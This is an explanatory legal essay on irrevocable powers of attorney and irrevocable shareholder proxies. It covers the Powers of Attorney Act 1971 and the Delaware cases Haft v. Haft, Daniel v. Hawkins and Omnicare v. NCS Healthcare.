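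Grower (2018), in *On the Relations between Agent and Principal*, supports the court's conclusions in principle but criticises its reasoning for neglecting fiduciary law, the rules that require agents to act loyally. He aims this criticism mainly at the judgment's treatment of trusts. It also applies to irrevocable authority, where courts need to decide how much loyalty an agent still owes once he has a security of his own. A practitioner's note in the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* (2016) was more favourable, describing the judgment as a clear confirmation that irrevocable authority is exceptional.

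Lord Sumption did not need to reject the treatise's view, because D&D also lost on his own wider test. But his reasons are the fullest modern statement of the English position, and the four other judges agreed with them.

### The Powers of Attorney Act 1971

Section 4 of the *Powers of Attorney Act 1971* sets the same two conditions for formal powers of attorney. The grantor must state in the document that the power is irrevocable, and must give it to secure either the holder's interest in property or an obligation owed to the holder. While that interest or obligation lasts, the grantor cannot revoke the power without the holder's consent. The grantor's death, incapacity or bankruptcy does not revoke it either, nor does winding up if the grantor is a company.

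Section 4 therefore gives a lender what Hunt wanted from Rousmanier, without a transfer of title. It also departs from *Watson v. King*, where the creditor's power ended with the shipowner's death. But it is narrower than other versions of the rule in two ways. The document must say that the power is irrevocable, whereas at common law a court can infer it. The obligation must also be owed to the holder, so a lender's brother who has no debt or title of his own would not qualify, though he could hold a power given as security in the United States.

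The Act replaced two provisions of the Law of Property Act 1925 that had put less weight on the power's purpose. One covered a power given "for valuable consideration" (in return for something of value) if the document called it irrevocable. The other covered a power that the document made irrevocable for up to a year, whether or not it was given for consideration. As worded, both seemed to protect the holder as well as people who bought property from him.

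The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, thought this absurd. *A Review on Irrevocable Power of Attorney* (Abdul Raof and Abdullah, 2020) quotes an example from the Commission's 1967 working paper. Someone persuades a gullible millionaire to sell him an "irrevocable" power of attorney for £100. The Commission asked whether the buyer could really go on managing the millionaire's affairs after the millionaire tried to dismiss him, died or became insane.

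The buyer paid £100 for the power, but the power does not secure repayment of that sum. The millionaire owes the buyer nothing, so he cannot end the power by paying a debt, as a borrower can. The example is a good reason to ask what a power protects as well as whether the holder paid for it. It also counts against Lord Justice Patten's suggestion that the general rule must give way to whatever the parties agree, since the millionaire had agreed.

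The Commission wanted powers given as security to be irrevocable "in the truest and fullest sense". It wanted grantors to remain free to revoke other powers, but people dealing with the holder of a power lasting up to a year to be able to assume that it had not been revoked. Parliament said little about these proposals. Lord Diplock told the House of Lords that the old provisions were obscure and perhaps in some cases "illusory", and that the Bill had gone through the Commons without discussion (Hansard, 1971). He described clause 4 as a special case on which he "need not linger".

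Lawyers now use fairly standard words to satisfy the section. *SDLTM31915*, a page of the UK tax authority's manual on stamp duty land tax, gives an example. In that example, the power is "irrevocable save with the consent of" the holder, and the grantor gives it "by way of security" for what he owes the holder under a named agreement.

The words about security also matter to buyers. Under section 5 of the *Powers of Attorney Act 1971*, if a document says that a power is irrevocable and given by way of security, someone who deals with the holder may assume that the grantor cannot revoke it alone, unless they know that it was not really given as security. If a lender sells a borrower's land under such a document, the buyer does not have to investigate the loan. But the words do not create a debt, so if the gullible millionaire signed the same form, he could still revoke the power against the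 man who paid him £100.

### Promoters, auctioneers and Lloyd's names

Three groups of older cases do not fit Lord Sumption's test. In *Carmichael's Case* (1896), the promoter of a public share offering had irrevocable authority to subscribe for shares on an investor's behalf. In *Van Praagh v. Everidge* (1902), which a higher court reversed on other grounds, a bidder for land could not withdraw the auctioneer's authority to sign the memorandum of sale once the hammer had fallen. In *Daly v. Lime Street Underwriting Agencies* (1987) and a later case, a Lloyd's "name", an investor who backs insurance policies with his own money, could not revoke his managing agent's authority to underwrite for him.

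Lord Sumption called these results "undoubtedly convenient", but said that they could not be analysed in the same way and that his judgment did not apply to them. The results are understandable, because a bidder who could withdraw between the fall of the hammer and the auctioneer's signature could escape a bad purchase after the seller had lost the other bidders. The auctioneer, meanwhile, might have no debt of his own for the authority to secure.

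A better explanation than convenience is that people other than the agent rely on these authorities. Sellers accept bids, companies issue shares and policyholders pay premiums on the understanding that the person who gave the authority will not withdraw it halfway through. Convenience alone would be far too broad a ground, because it would have been convenient for D&D's other creditors if the liquidators had collected the A$874,928.81, and many dismissed agents could say that it would be simpler to let them finish the job.

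The American definition can partly explain this, because it allows a power to protect a third person. An auctioneer's authority to sign for the winning bidder could count as security for the bidder's duty to the seller. A Lloyd's name is harder to explain this way, because he authorises his agent to make new contracts with people he owes nothing yet. Lord Sumption left the cases standing but did not make reliance a third ground, so for now they are best treated as exceptions for particular markets.

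## Haft v. Haft (1995) and Daniel v. Hawkins (2023): irrevocable votes in a company

In *Haft v. Haft* (1995), the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, held that a shareholder in a Delaware company can give someone an irrevocable proxy to protect that person's wish to keep his job. Marshall would have rejected that interest, and Lord Sumption probably would have too. But Delaware judges read such proxies strictly. In *Daniel v. Hawkins* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a proxy, then almost 26 years old, over a controlling block of shares would not bind an outsider who bought the shares.

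### Section 212(e)

Delaware law matters because so many American companies incorporate there. Section 212(e) of the state's company statute (FindLaw, *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations*, version current in January 2026) makes a proxy irrevocable if the document states that it is irrevocable and the proxy is "coupled with an interest sufficient in law to support an irrevocable power". That interest may be in the stock or in "the corporation generally".

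The courts take the first condition literally. In *Eliason v. Englehart* (1999), a shareholder had given a proxy over 3,928 shares, and both sides agreed that the holder had a sufficient interest. But the words "Irrevocable Proxy" appeared only in the acknowledgement of the shareholder's signature, not in the proxy itself. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the shareholder could revoke it.

Under the second condition, the proxy is irrevocable "only as long as" the interest lasts. If a borrower gives his lender a ten-year irrevocable proxy and repays the loan in the fourth year, he can revoke the proxy then, unless the lender has another interest to rely on. Under the statute, a proxy also lapses after three years unless it provides for a longer period, so a lender with a twenty-year loan needs to write the longer term into the document.

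Lenders take these proxies so they can replace the board of a borrower that defaults. In *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Upholds Secured Lenders Proxy*, the law firm Goldberg Kohn argues that a lender who replaces the board before the borrower files for bankruptcy, and who follows the loan documents, should not be barred by the automatic stay, the rule that stops creditors from acting once a bankruptcy begins. Buyers of companies also use irrevocable proxies to secure votes for a merger in advance. In *Haft*, a seller wanted one so he could give up his shares and keep running the company.

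### Herbert Haft's sale to his son

Herbert Haft founded Dart Group Corporation and had been its chief executive since 1960. The public could buy Dart's Class A shares, which carried no votes. Only the Haft family had ever owned the voting Class B shares. Herbert's 172,730 Class B shares were 57 per cent of the total, enough to elect the whole board.

On 28 July 1993, during a bitter family dispute that included his divorce, Herbert sold all 172,730 shares to his younger son, Ronald, for $13,818,400, or $80 a share. Ronald paid $2.8 million in cash and gave his father a note for the other $11,018,400, due in August 2013, along with a "lifetime" irrevocable proxy over the shares. Chancellor Allen, who decided the case, observed that the proxy made it more likely that Herbert would keep choosing Dart's board even if the divorce court divided the proceeds of the sale.

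Ronald became Dart's president, a post his brother Robert had held, but soon fell out with his father, Herbert. Ronald said his employment contract gave him an option to buy 197,048 new Class B shares, and he sued Dart when the board refused to honour it. The proxy covered only the shares that Herbert had sold, and an irrevocable proxy over particular shares does not stop a company from issuing more. If Ronald had obtained the new shares, Herbert's votes would have fallen from 57 per cent of the total to about 35 per cent, and Ronald would have had about 44 per cent free of the proxy.

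On 30 June 1995 Ronald wrote to his father revoking the proxy. He then asked the court to declare that the revocation was valid or, alternatively, that he could revoke the proxy once he had paid off the note.

### Security for the unpaid price

The two men agreed that a security interest in the shares would support an irrevocable proxy, but not on whether Herbert had such an interest. Ronald swore that he had never intended to create one, and pointed out that he had refused to sign a formal pledge agreement his father later sent him.

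Allen held that a contract means what a reasonable person would take the parties' words and acts to mean, so Ronald's private intentions did not matter. The note he signed had a paragraph headed "Collateral", under which the shares secured the debt. His later refusal to sign a longer document could not undo that.

Delaware law at the time also required a debtor to transfer share certificates to the creditor or to someone the creditor designated. The law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering had the certificates. Herbert said the firm held them for him, Ronald said it held them for Ronald, and the firm believed it held them for both. Ronald's only evidence was his own affidavit, and Allen held that either of the other two accounts would satisfy the requirement. The rule was meant to give other creditors the warning that Rousmanier's lacked. A debtor who cannot produce his certificates will have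 trouble persuading anyone that he owns the shares free and clear.

So the proxy was irrevocable when Ronald tried to revoke it. An English court would probably have decided this part of the case the same way, if the document met the requirements for a power of attorney, because Ronald owed his father a debt and had given him the votes partly to protect it. But if the note had been Herbert's only interest, Ronald could have taken back control of the company by paying the $11 million and the interest due on it.

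### The chief executive's interest in his job

Herbert said he had two other interests in Dart. He owned 122,747 of the non-voting Class A shares, and he was chief executive. Once he sold his voting shares, a new board could dismiss him, and the proxy gave him substantial protection against that.

An earlier Delaware case, *In re Chilson* (1933), was an obstacle for Herbert. A court officer's report in that case, which the Court of Chancery confirmed, had suggested that only an interest in the stock itself could make a proxy irrevocable. The remark was not necessary to the decision, so it did not bind later judges, but lawyers respected it because there was so little other authority. Under this test, Herbert's security interest could make his proxy irrevocable, but his job could not. The test is close to Marshall's definition of a power coupled with an interest, applied to shares instead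 of ships.

In 1967 the Delaware legislature rewrote the company statute and added the sentence that allows "an interest in the corporation generally". Allen thought the change was apparently meant to override *Chilson*. But it did not settle his case, because the interest still had to be "sufficient in law", and the legislature had not listed which interests qualified.

Two older decisions from other states supported Herbert's position. In *Deibler v. Chas. H. Elliott Co.* (1951), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied Delaware law to a man who had sold his shares but kept an irrevocable proxy to secure the price and protect his employment contract. The court held that the proxy remained irrevocable after the buyer paid. The Michigan Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Ecclestone v. Indialantic, Inc.* (1947).

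Allen followed them and held that Herbert's interest as Dart's senior executive was enough, so the proxy would stay irrevocable even if Ronald paid the note. He was evidently reluctant, because he thought that a rule allowing an interest in a salaried office to support an irrevocable proxy "seems mischievous" in its possible economic effects. But the statute had changed, and the only decisions anyone had found on the point favoured Herbert. Allen did not decide whether the Class A shares would also have been enough. Herbert had pledged them for a loan that was now in default, which complicated the question.

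This result is hard to reconcile with *Bailey*. Herbert was allowed to keep his votes so that he could go on earning a salary, yet D&D could not keep its authority in order to collect commission that Angove's already owed it. The best justification is that Herbert sold a controlling block of shares and kept the votes as part of the bargain, whereas an ordinary agent gives up nothing comparable when he takes the job. But Allen's holding rests on Herbert's office, not on his sale of the shares, so it could also help a manager who had never owned any.

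It also weakens the words "only as long as". A lender cannot prolong his own interest, because the borrower can always repay. Herbert could use the proxy to elect directors who would keep him as chief executive, and Ronald could not revoke the proxy as long as Herbert held that position. In practice the arrangement could last until Herbert retired, died, or lost control in some other way, such as through a large issue of new shares.

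### Votes and ownership

The harm Allen had in mind arises when the person who votes is not the person who gains or loses by the result. Suppose someone offers to buy a company for $20 million more than its shares are worth. A woman who owns 57 per cent of it would gain $11.4 million. But the chief executive holds an irrevocable proxy to vote her shares, and he owns no shares himself and would lose a job that pays $1 million a year. He has a strong reason to vote against the sale, even though ten years of his salary would be less than her gain. Allen gave a cruder example, in which the proxy holder refuses to elect a board that will choose the best investments unless somebody pays him on the side.

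An ordinary proxy causes little trouble of this kind because it usually lasts only a short time and the owner can revoke it. If the woman's proxy had been revocable, she could have taken her votes back as soon as the offer arrived. In effect, an owner who leaves a revocable proxy in place keeps deciding that the holder will vote in her interest. She cannot reconsider once the proxy is irrevocable.

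The *Chilson* rule is attractive partly because it excludes proxy holders with no stake in the shares. It does not remove the problem, because even a secured lender's interests differ from an owner's. Suppose a block of shares is worth $100 million and its owner owes $80 million to a lender who can recover the debt only from the shares. The company could invest in a project that would leave the shares worth either $200 million or $40 million, with equal probability.

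| | No project | Average result with project |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $100 million | $120 million |
| Lender's part | $80 million | $60 million |
| Owner's part | $20 million | $60 million |

The project is worth $20 million on average, but a lender with the votes would turn it down, because he still receives only $80 million if it succeeds and loses half of that if it fails. An owner with the votes might accept a project that was bad on average, since the lender would bear most of the loss. So the company isn't always better off when the owner votes. Allen's argument does establish that the holder's decisions are likely to improve as his interests come closer to those of the shareholders as a whole.

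Ronald has little reason to complain, since he knew what he was buying and presumably paid less for shares without votes. But the public investors in Class A shares had no say in the bargain. They had always depended on Herbert's judgement, and after the sale he had 172,730 fewer shares of his own at stake if he judged badly.

Delaware courts have since applied this concern more widely. For example, judges are reluctant to second-guess a merger that independent shareholders have approved. Justice Valihura explained in *Daniel v. Hawkins* (2023) that the vote deserves this respect because the people who cast it have their own money at stake. Courts therefore scrutinize purchases of votes. *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982) held that the legality of buying votes without the shares depends on the purpose. *Crown EMAK Partners v. Kurz* (2010) allowed a disputed purchase because the buyer had acquired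 the economic interest in the shares along with the votes.

### Interests that belong to someone else

In *Zohar II v. FSAR Holdings* (2017), the Court of Chancery limited the *Haft* rule. According to the law firm Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Determines When A Proxy Is Irrevocable*, the court accepted that almost any sort of interest might be enough but required it to belong to the proxy holder. If a shareholder gives his votes to one company to protect a debt he owes to another, the votes and the debt are not "coupled", and he can revoke the proxy.

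This is closer to section 4 of the English Act of 1971 than to the Restatement, which lets a trustee hold a power as security for a lender. According to the firm, the rule keeps the holder from voting in a way that doesn't fit the purpose of the proxy. A lender can be expected to vote to protect its loan, but a company that only holds the lender's proxy might have other aims. The rule is also a risk for lenders who leave such matters to a separate manager or affiliate, because a proxy in the manager's name may be revocable even though the debt is real.

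California, unlike Delaware, lists the interests that qualify. It did not allow irrevocable proxies until 1931, when it began to allow those "coupled with an interest". As California Corporate & Securities Law's *Revoking An Irrevocable Proxy* (2016) explains, the present statute names particular categories, such as a pledge of the shares. It also includes any proxy given to secure a duty or protect a title, which is much the same test that the Restatement applies to powers given as security. A list makes the answer easier to predict, but a holder with an unusual interest has to fit it into a named category or find a duty or a title behind it. In Delaware he can argue that it is an interest in the corporation generally.

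### Removing Joseph Pike

The proxy in *Hawkins* began as an emergency measure. In 1994 a French drug company licensed the abortion drug mifepristone to the Population Council, a family-planning non-profit. The Council chose an investor, Joseph Pike, to bring the drug to the American market. He set up a chain of companies, with Danco Laboratories as the operating business, and controlled all of them through his 100 shares in N.D. Management. He raised about $13.35 million from investors.

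In 1996 the Council learned that Pike had pleaded guilty that year to forgery over a 1985 transaction and had told neither the Council nor his investors. It sued to remove him and threatened to cancel the sublicence, which would have ended the project. In January 1997 Pike agreed to sell 75 of his 100 shares and give up the votes on the other 25. In return he would receive half of the distributions on the 75 shares, up to $21.875 million, with $3.5 million of that advanced as a loan. He would also receive $300,000 a year for five years as a consultant.

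Because the share transfers would take time and the Council wanted Pike out at once, he signed an irrevocable proxy on 5 February 1997. It gave the votes on all 100 shares to three of the investors' representatives: Bradley Daniel, Brian Freeman and Jeff Rush. In *Hawkins v. Daniel* (2022), Vice Chancellor Laster found that the proxy was an interim step toward a more conventional arrangement, in which the investors would own the project through a new company and elect its board.

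The parties never put in place the arrangement that was meant to follow the proxy. MedApproach, a partnership that Daniel ran, bought Pike's 75 shares, mostly with money from an investor named Gregory Hawkins, who later transferred his interest to his wife, Sharon. In 1999 a successor partnership, also called MedApproach, took over the shares and signed an agreement to be bound by the proxy. Freeman resigned as a proxy holder that year, writing that the role would no longer be necessary once the refinancing and restructuring were finished. The American regulator approved mifepristone in 2000. By 2001 the investors had paid Pike everything they owed him, and he had no way to return to the company.

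Mr Hawkins then asked Daniel to give up the proxy, but Daniel replied that it was irrevocable. In 2013 Mrs Hawkins tried and failed to have a New York federal court declare it invalid. Her best opportunity came in 2021, when the partnership's term ended. She owned 88 per cent of the partnership and refused to extend the term, so it had to wind up and dispose of its assets. The Hawkinses wanted to buy the 75 shares free of Daniel's proxy.

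The Delaware courts did not have to decide whether Daniel still had an interest that made the proxy irrevocable, because Mrs Hawkins asked only the narrower question of whether the proxy would bind a buyer. There is reason to doubt that Daniel still had such an interest, since Pike had signed the proxy to persuade the investors to finance the settlement, and they had long since done so.

### Whether the proxy ran with the shares

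A proxy that binds later owners is said to run with the shares. Daniel argued that this one did, because Pike had made it irrevocable and had agreed that it should last for as long as the law allowed. Laster replied that he was confusing three separate matters:

1. Irrevocability concerns whether the owner who gave the proxy can withdraw it.
2. Duration concerns how long it lasts.
3. Running with the shares concerns whether it binds the next owner.

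A proxy can have any of these features without the others. A shareholder might give a thirty-day proxy that binds anyone who buys the shares during that period, or an irrevocable ten-year proxy that ends as soon as he sells the shares.

Delaware courts require plain words for each of them. If an irrevocable proxy is ambiguous, the judge looks only at the document and resolves any doubt in favour of the owner of the shares, rather than hearing evidence about what the parties intended, as with an ordinary contract. Valihura based this rule on the danger of separating votes from ownership, which is greater when the separation is irrevocable and greater still when it survives a sale. Daniel was asking the court to let him vote the shares of a future owner who had not chosen him and could not remove him.

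There is another good reason to keep to the document, although neither court relied on it. A buyer in 2021 who took no part in the 1997 negotiations could read the proxy before paying for the shares, but she couldn't question the people who negotiated it. By then one of the three holders had died, and Laster thought the surviving witnesses' memories of events more than twenty years earlier were too unreliable to support findings without corroboration.

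The proxy had no clause about a new owner. It defined the "Stockholder" as Joseph Pike and allowed the holders to vote the shares in his "name, place and stead". The courts had considered similar language in *TR Investors, LLC, et al. v. Arie Genger* (2010), in which a family trust had given Arie Genger a proxy over shares "now or hereafter owned by the Trust". When the shares went to an investment group, the trust no longer owned them, so Genger lost the votes. The judge remarked that Genger could easily have protected himself with a sentence such as "this Proxy shall bind any subsequent transferees".

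Daniel relied on a clause under which the proxy would not end "by any act of the Stockholder" or by "any other event". A sale is an act of the stockholder, but the clause could also be read to cover only what Pike might do while he still owned the shares, such as writing a letter of revocation. That ambiguity was enough to defeat Daniel's argument.

His most persuasive argument, in Valihura's view, was that the same clause provided for the proxy to survive the stockholder's death. When a shareholder dies, his shares pass to his estate, so the parties must have expected the proxy to bind at least one new owner. But this argument supported only one possible reading of the clause. An estate stands in the dead man's place and pays his debts, and it would be reasonable to bind an estate without binding a buyer who pays full price.

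Daniel also pointed to a sentence that made the proxy binding on "Stockholder and the Holders and their respective heirs" and "permitted assigns". Both courts spent several pages on the word "their", the missing comma before "and", and the difference between an assign and a transferee. They concluded that the sentence could refer only to people who took over the holders' rights, and not to people who bought the shares.

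### The addendum

The strongest evidence against Daniel was on the signature page. Under the original plan, a group of investors would have bought Pike's 75 shares. When MedApproach became the only buyer instead, the Council's lawyer added a paragraph in which MedApproach agreed to be bound by the proxy as if it were the stockholder. That paragraph would have been unnecessary if the proxy already bound every later owner.

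Daniel called the paragraph "belt and suspenders", an extra precaution. Lawyers often draft that way, and this explanation might have been enough on its own. But the addendum also forbade MedApproach to transfer the shares to its affiliates, owners or nominees unless they too agreed to be bound, and it placed no such restriction on a sale to an outsider. The parties had therefore thought about future transfers and knew how to restrict them, but restricted only transfers to parties connected with MedApproach.

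Valihura treated the addendum as part of the proxy because it was on the same page as Pike's signature and had the same date. She could therefore consider it without breaking the rule against outside evidence. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed Laster's decision because the proxy was at best ambiguous, so it would not bind an unaffiliated buyer.

This may not settle Mrs Hawkins's position. She had been an owner of the original MedApproach, and the addendum applied to its owners as well as its affiliates. The courts declared that the partnership could sell to "an unaffiliated third party" without asking the buyer to sign up to the proxy, and Daniel might argue that she is not one. Laster also declined to decide whether Daniel, who controlled the winding-up through his own company, had a duty to sell the shares free of the proxy to get the best price. He thought it was too early because no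 sale was pending.

### Buyers who know about the proxy

Laster had given a further reason, which recalls Marshall's argument about the dead shipowner. A proxy holder votes in the owner's place, so he can do only what the owner could do. Once Pike had sold his shares, he had no votes for anyone to cast on his behalf. On this view, even an irrevocable proxy ends when the shares are sold, unless clear words provide otherwise and the buyer knows about them. Laster took this rule from a comment in the third Restatement, published in 2006. Daniel objected that nobody could have had it in mind in 1997. Valihura cited older cases in which votes had followed the shares, but found it unnecessary to decide whether the rule was Delaware law in 1997.

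Marshall's critics thought that a power could bind a new owner. Laster noted that the common law accepts this for a power given as security, if the buyer knows of it, but does not extend the rule to every irrevocable proxy. The difference makes some sense, because a buyer who knows that a lender has a power over the shares can find out how much the seller owes and deduct it from the price. With a proxy that protects someone's job, there is no such amount to deduct, and the buyer cannot end the proxy by paying.

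Several states have nonetheless chosen to bind any buyer who knows of an irrevocable proxy:

| Law | Buyer who knows of the proxy | Buyer who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, no clear words about later owners | Takes free | Takes free |
| Delaware, clear words about later owners | Bound | Takes free |
| California and New York | Bound | Can revoke, unless the share certificate discloses the proxy |
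| Texas | Bound | Takes free |

This makes the choice of law important. Pike's proxy provided that California law would govern it, but both sides argued the case under Delaware law and the courts accepted this. California law might have helped Mrs Hawkins, because Laster thought that none of the listed interests supported the proxy. But it might have hurt her if Daniel had shown an interest that did, because she could hardly have claimed not to know about the proxy, and California law does not require special words to bind a buyer who knows.

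Courts read other parts of a proxy just as narrowly. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Guidance on Drafting Proxies* (2023) describes a bankruptcy case in which a creditor held a proxy to do what the shareholder might do "if present and acting itself". The court thought this naturally referred to votes at a meeting and would not read the words to cover written consents, which shareholders often sign instead of meeting. Pike's proxy did mention consents, so its drafter had foreseen that problem but not the problem of a sale.

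In a more recent case, *Ropko v. McNeill*, the court had to decide whether there was a proxy at all. The dispute, over a limited liability company, began in November 2024. McNeill relied on a voting agreement to justify making himself the company's only officer. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court held that the agreement did not authorise him to cast anyone else's votes or sign a consent for them. A person who breaks a promise to vote as McNeill wishes may be liable, but he has to go to court to enforce the promise, whereas a proxy would let him cast her vote himself.

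### What the Hawkins proxy cost

Two offers for MedApproach's assets give some idea of what the votes were worth. In March 2021 Mr Hawkins proposed to pay between $12 million and $15 million for the 75 shares, on condition that they came free of the proxy. Daniel then asked the project's other investors for bids, and only Rush replied. He offered $5 million for 80 per cent of everything the partnership owned, on the assumption that the proxy would remain. The courts took this to value the whole partnership at $6.125 million, about half of Mr Hawkins's lowest figure. (Dividing $5 million by 80 per cent actually gives $6.25 million.)

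The offers suggest that control of a profitable company was worth a good deal, as one would expect, but they cannot show how much, and they do not establish that the proxy halved the value of the shares. The offers were for different things, since the partnership also owned a small direct interest in the business, worth 2.71 per cent of its profits. Rush was himself one of the holders of the proxy and faced no competing bid. Mr Hawkins was even less of an ordinary buyer, because his wife owned 88 per cent of the seller. If he had paid $12 million, about $10.6 million would have gone to her, before fees and taxes. Neither sale took place, and nobody tested either price against the market.

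Daniel's fees are better documented. A 1998 letter allowed him to receive $300,000 a year for serving as a holder, and with inflation this had risen to $500,000 by 2020. He had earned a total of about $10.3 million, plus $3,000 for each day he spent on litigation about the project. Danco's parent partnership paid the fees, so all of its investors bore the cost. MedApproach was entitled to about 17.7 per cent of the profits, so its share of the cost would be roughly $1.8 million.

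Some of that money paid for necessary oversight of the business, and a replacement would also have wanted to be paid. Mr Hawkins had also negotiated and signed the 1998 letter. But the fees gave Daniel a strong reason to keep the proxy after its original purpose had gone. The proxy let him control N.D. Management, which in turn controlled the partnership that paid him. The owners of 75 per cent of N.D. Management could not vote him out, and the surest way to be rid of him was to sell their shares to someone else.

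## Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare (2003): a merger locked up in advance

A buyer can use irrevocable proxies as part of a lock-up, an arrangement that commits votes, shares or assets to one merger partner before the shareholders decide. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc.* (2003), two shareholders with about 65 per cent of the votes in NCS Healthcare had given a buyer irrevocable proxies to approve its merger with the company. The Delaware Supreme Court refused, by three votes to two, to let the buyer use them. The judges accepted that shareholders can generally commit their own votes, but the majority objected that the directors had agreed to terms that left the company no way to withdraw when a better offer arrived.

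### Two bidders for an insolvent company

NCS supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. Its shares traded above $20 in January 1999, but by early 2001 it was in default on about $350 million of debt and its shares sold for between 9 and 50 cents. Its advisers approached more than fifty possible buyers and investors. Only one showed any interest, at $190 million, which would not have repaid even the senior bank loans.

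Between July 2001 and February 2002, Omnicare, a competitor of NCS, made three proposals to buy NCS's assets in bankruptcy. The offers rose from $225 million to about $314 million, but each would have left nothing for the shareholders. Genesis Health Ventures then proposed a merger that would repay the creditors and give the shareholders some Genesis stock. Omnicare had once outbid Genesis for another company at the last minute, and Genesis refused to be a stalking horse, a first bidder whose offer merely draws out a higher one. An NCS director recalled hearing that Genesis wanted a "pretty much bulletproof deal". In early July 2002 NCS agreed to negotiate with Genesis alone.

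Omnicare noticed that NCS's share price was rising and suspected a deal with a competitor. On 26 July it sent a letter offering to repay the debt and pay $3 a share in cash, provided it could first carry out due diligence, an inspection of NCS's business and accounts. The exclusivity agreement stopped NCS from returning Omnicare's calls, but NCS's adviser used the letter to press Genesis for a better offer. The next day Genesis raised its offer for the shares by 80 per cent, to one Genesis share for every ten NCS shares, or about $1.60 per NCS share. It gave NCS until midnight on 28 July to accept.

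NCS's four directors accepted because they thought Omnicare might withdraw after inspecting the business, and they did not want to lose Genesis while they waited. Their lawyers had warned them that once they signed, shareholder approval would be certain even if the board changed its recommendation.

Omnicare kept bidding anyway:

| Date | Event | Price per NCS share |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2002 | NCS signs with Genesis | About $1.60 in Genesis shares |
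| 1 August | Omnicare sues and announces an offer to buy the shares directly | $3.50 in cash, with conditions |
| 6 October | Omnicare drops its conditions | $3.50 in cash |
| 21 October | NCS's board withdraws its support for the Genesis merger | |
| 22 November | The Court of Chancery refuses to stop the merger | |
| 10 December | The Delaware Supreme Court stops it | |
| Afterwards | Genesis raises its offer | $3.50 in Genesis shares |
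| Afterwards | Omnicare wins | $5.50 in cash |

The last two prices come from *Omnicare's Silver Lining* (Laster, 2012), an article by the judge who later decided *Hawkins* in the Court of Chancery. The shareholders received $5.50 a share, about $92 million more in total than Genesis had offered on the night NCS signed. Omnicare also paid Genesis $22 million.

### How the lock-up worked

Jon Outcalt, the chairman of NCS, and Kevin Shaw, its chief executive, each promised to vote all his shares for the Genesis merger and not to transfer them before the vote. Each also gave Genesis an irrevocable proxy in case he changed his mind. The judges did not question whether Genesis's interest in the merger was enough to make these proxies irrevocable.

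NCS agreed to a force-the-vote clause, which required it to hold a shareholder vote on the merger even if its board no longer recommended the deal. Genesis also insisted that the agreement contain no effective fiduciary out, a clause that lets a board leave a merger agreement when its duties to shareholders require it.

Most of the votes belonged to Outcalt and Shaw because NCS had two classes of shares. A Class A share carried one vote and a Class B share carried ten, although they were otherwise almost identical. The court's figures for each man's holdings give these totals:

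| | Shares | Votes | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcalt | 3,678,149 | 34,962,923 | 49.2% |
| Shaw | 1,170,039 | 11,440,245 | 16.1% |
| Everyone else | 18,868,621 | 24,610,531 | 34.7% |
| Total | 23,716,809 | 71,013,699 | 100% |

The merger needed 35,506,850 votes. Outcalt was about 544,000 short of that on his own, so Genesis needed Shaw's votes as well. Outcalt and Shaw owned only 20.4 per cent of the shares, but together they had 46,403,168 votes, enough to pass the merger even if every other shareholder voted against it.

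Genesis needed all three protections. If Outcalt and Shaw had kept their votes, they could have joined the other shareholders in rejecting the merger. If NCS had not promised to hold a vote, the board could have cancelled the vote in October, when it stopped supporting the merger. A fiduciary out would have let the board end the agreement, leaving Genesis with nothing to vote on, because the proxies covered only a vote for the Genesis merger.

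Omnicare first argued that, under NCS's charter, the company's founding document, Outcalt and Shaw had automatically converted their Class B shares into Class A shares, with one vote each, by giving the proxies. That would have cut their share of the votes from 65 per cent to about 16 per cent, and the other shareholders could have defeated the merger. The Court of Chancery read the charter differently, so Omnicare and the shareholders who had also sued needed to show that the directors had breached their duties.

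### The majority's reasons

Under the business judgment rule, judges usually leave business decisions to directors who have acted honestly, on proper information and without a conflict of interest. But judges look harder at what directors do to fend off a rival bidder. Under *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the directors must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and that their response was proportionate. A response fails automatically if it is coercive (it forces the directors' preferred deal on the shareholders) or preclusive (it prevents the shareholders from accepting anyone else's).

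The Court of Chancery had applied this test and found the lock-up reasonable, since NCS was close to bankruptcy and Genesis would not sign without it. The parties postponed the shareholders' meeting to give the Delaware Supreme Court time to rule, and it reversed in a short order, *Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc.* (2002). Justice Holland's full opinion followed in April 2003. He assumed that the directors had taken proper care in choosing Genesis, but held that they had no authority to protect the merger so completely. The three terms made it "mathematically impossible" for any other proposal, however good, to succeed, so they were both preclusive and coercive.

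Laster agrees with the result but not with this part of the reasoning. He calls the finding of coercion a non sequitur, because the other shareholders could vote against the merger without penalty and then ask a court to set a fair cash price for their shares. Their votes could not change the outcome, but that is often true of a minority. He also thinks it is circular to strike down a majority's approval in order to protect the majority's right to approve.

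The opinion's other ground is more persuasive. Holland held that directors owe their duties continuously, even after they sign a merger agreement. By giving up any way to leave the Genesis deal, the NCS board had disabled itself "at a time when the board's own judgment is most important", which was when a better offer arrived. The minority depended entirely on the directors because it could not protect itself by voting. Holland cited the American Law Institute's Restatement of Contracts, under which a fiduciary's promise to violate his duty is unenforceable. Genesis therefore could not enforce a promise that the directors had no authority to make.

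This reasoning could invalidate too many contracts, since almost every contract limits what directors can do later. A board that signs a ten-year lease can't abandon it without liability in the third year just because rents have fallen. Holland answered in a footnote that the board alone decides on such contracts, whereas a merger also needs the shareholders' approval. On this view, directors may bind the company to a lease because their decision is complete when they sign it. Their work on a merger continues until the shareholders vote, so they can't promise in advance to ignore what they learn before then.

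### The dissents

Chief Justice Veasey thought the majority had judged the directors by what happened later. He said Genesis was the "only game in town" in July 2002. Omnicare had spent a year trying to buy NCS's assets cheaply in bankruptcy, and its letter proposing $3 a share left it free to withdraw. If the directors had demanded a fiduciary out, Genesis would have left, and the shareholders might have received nothing. He wrote that "certainty itself has value" because a buyer may pay more if it knows the deal will close.

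He also thought Outcalt and Shaw were entitled to decide the matter. They had more money in NCS than anyone else, they would receive the same price per share as the other shareholders, and nobody had shown that they had a conflict of interest. The Class A shareholders had bought their shares knowing that the Class B holders could outvote them. Since the two men had in effect already cast the deciding votes, he thought the minority had no decision left that anyone could coerce.

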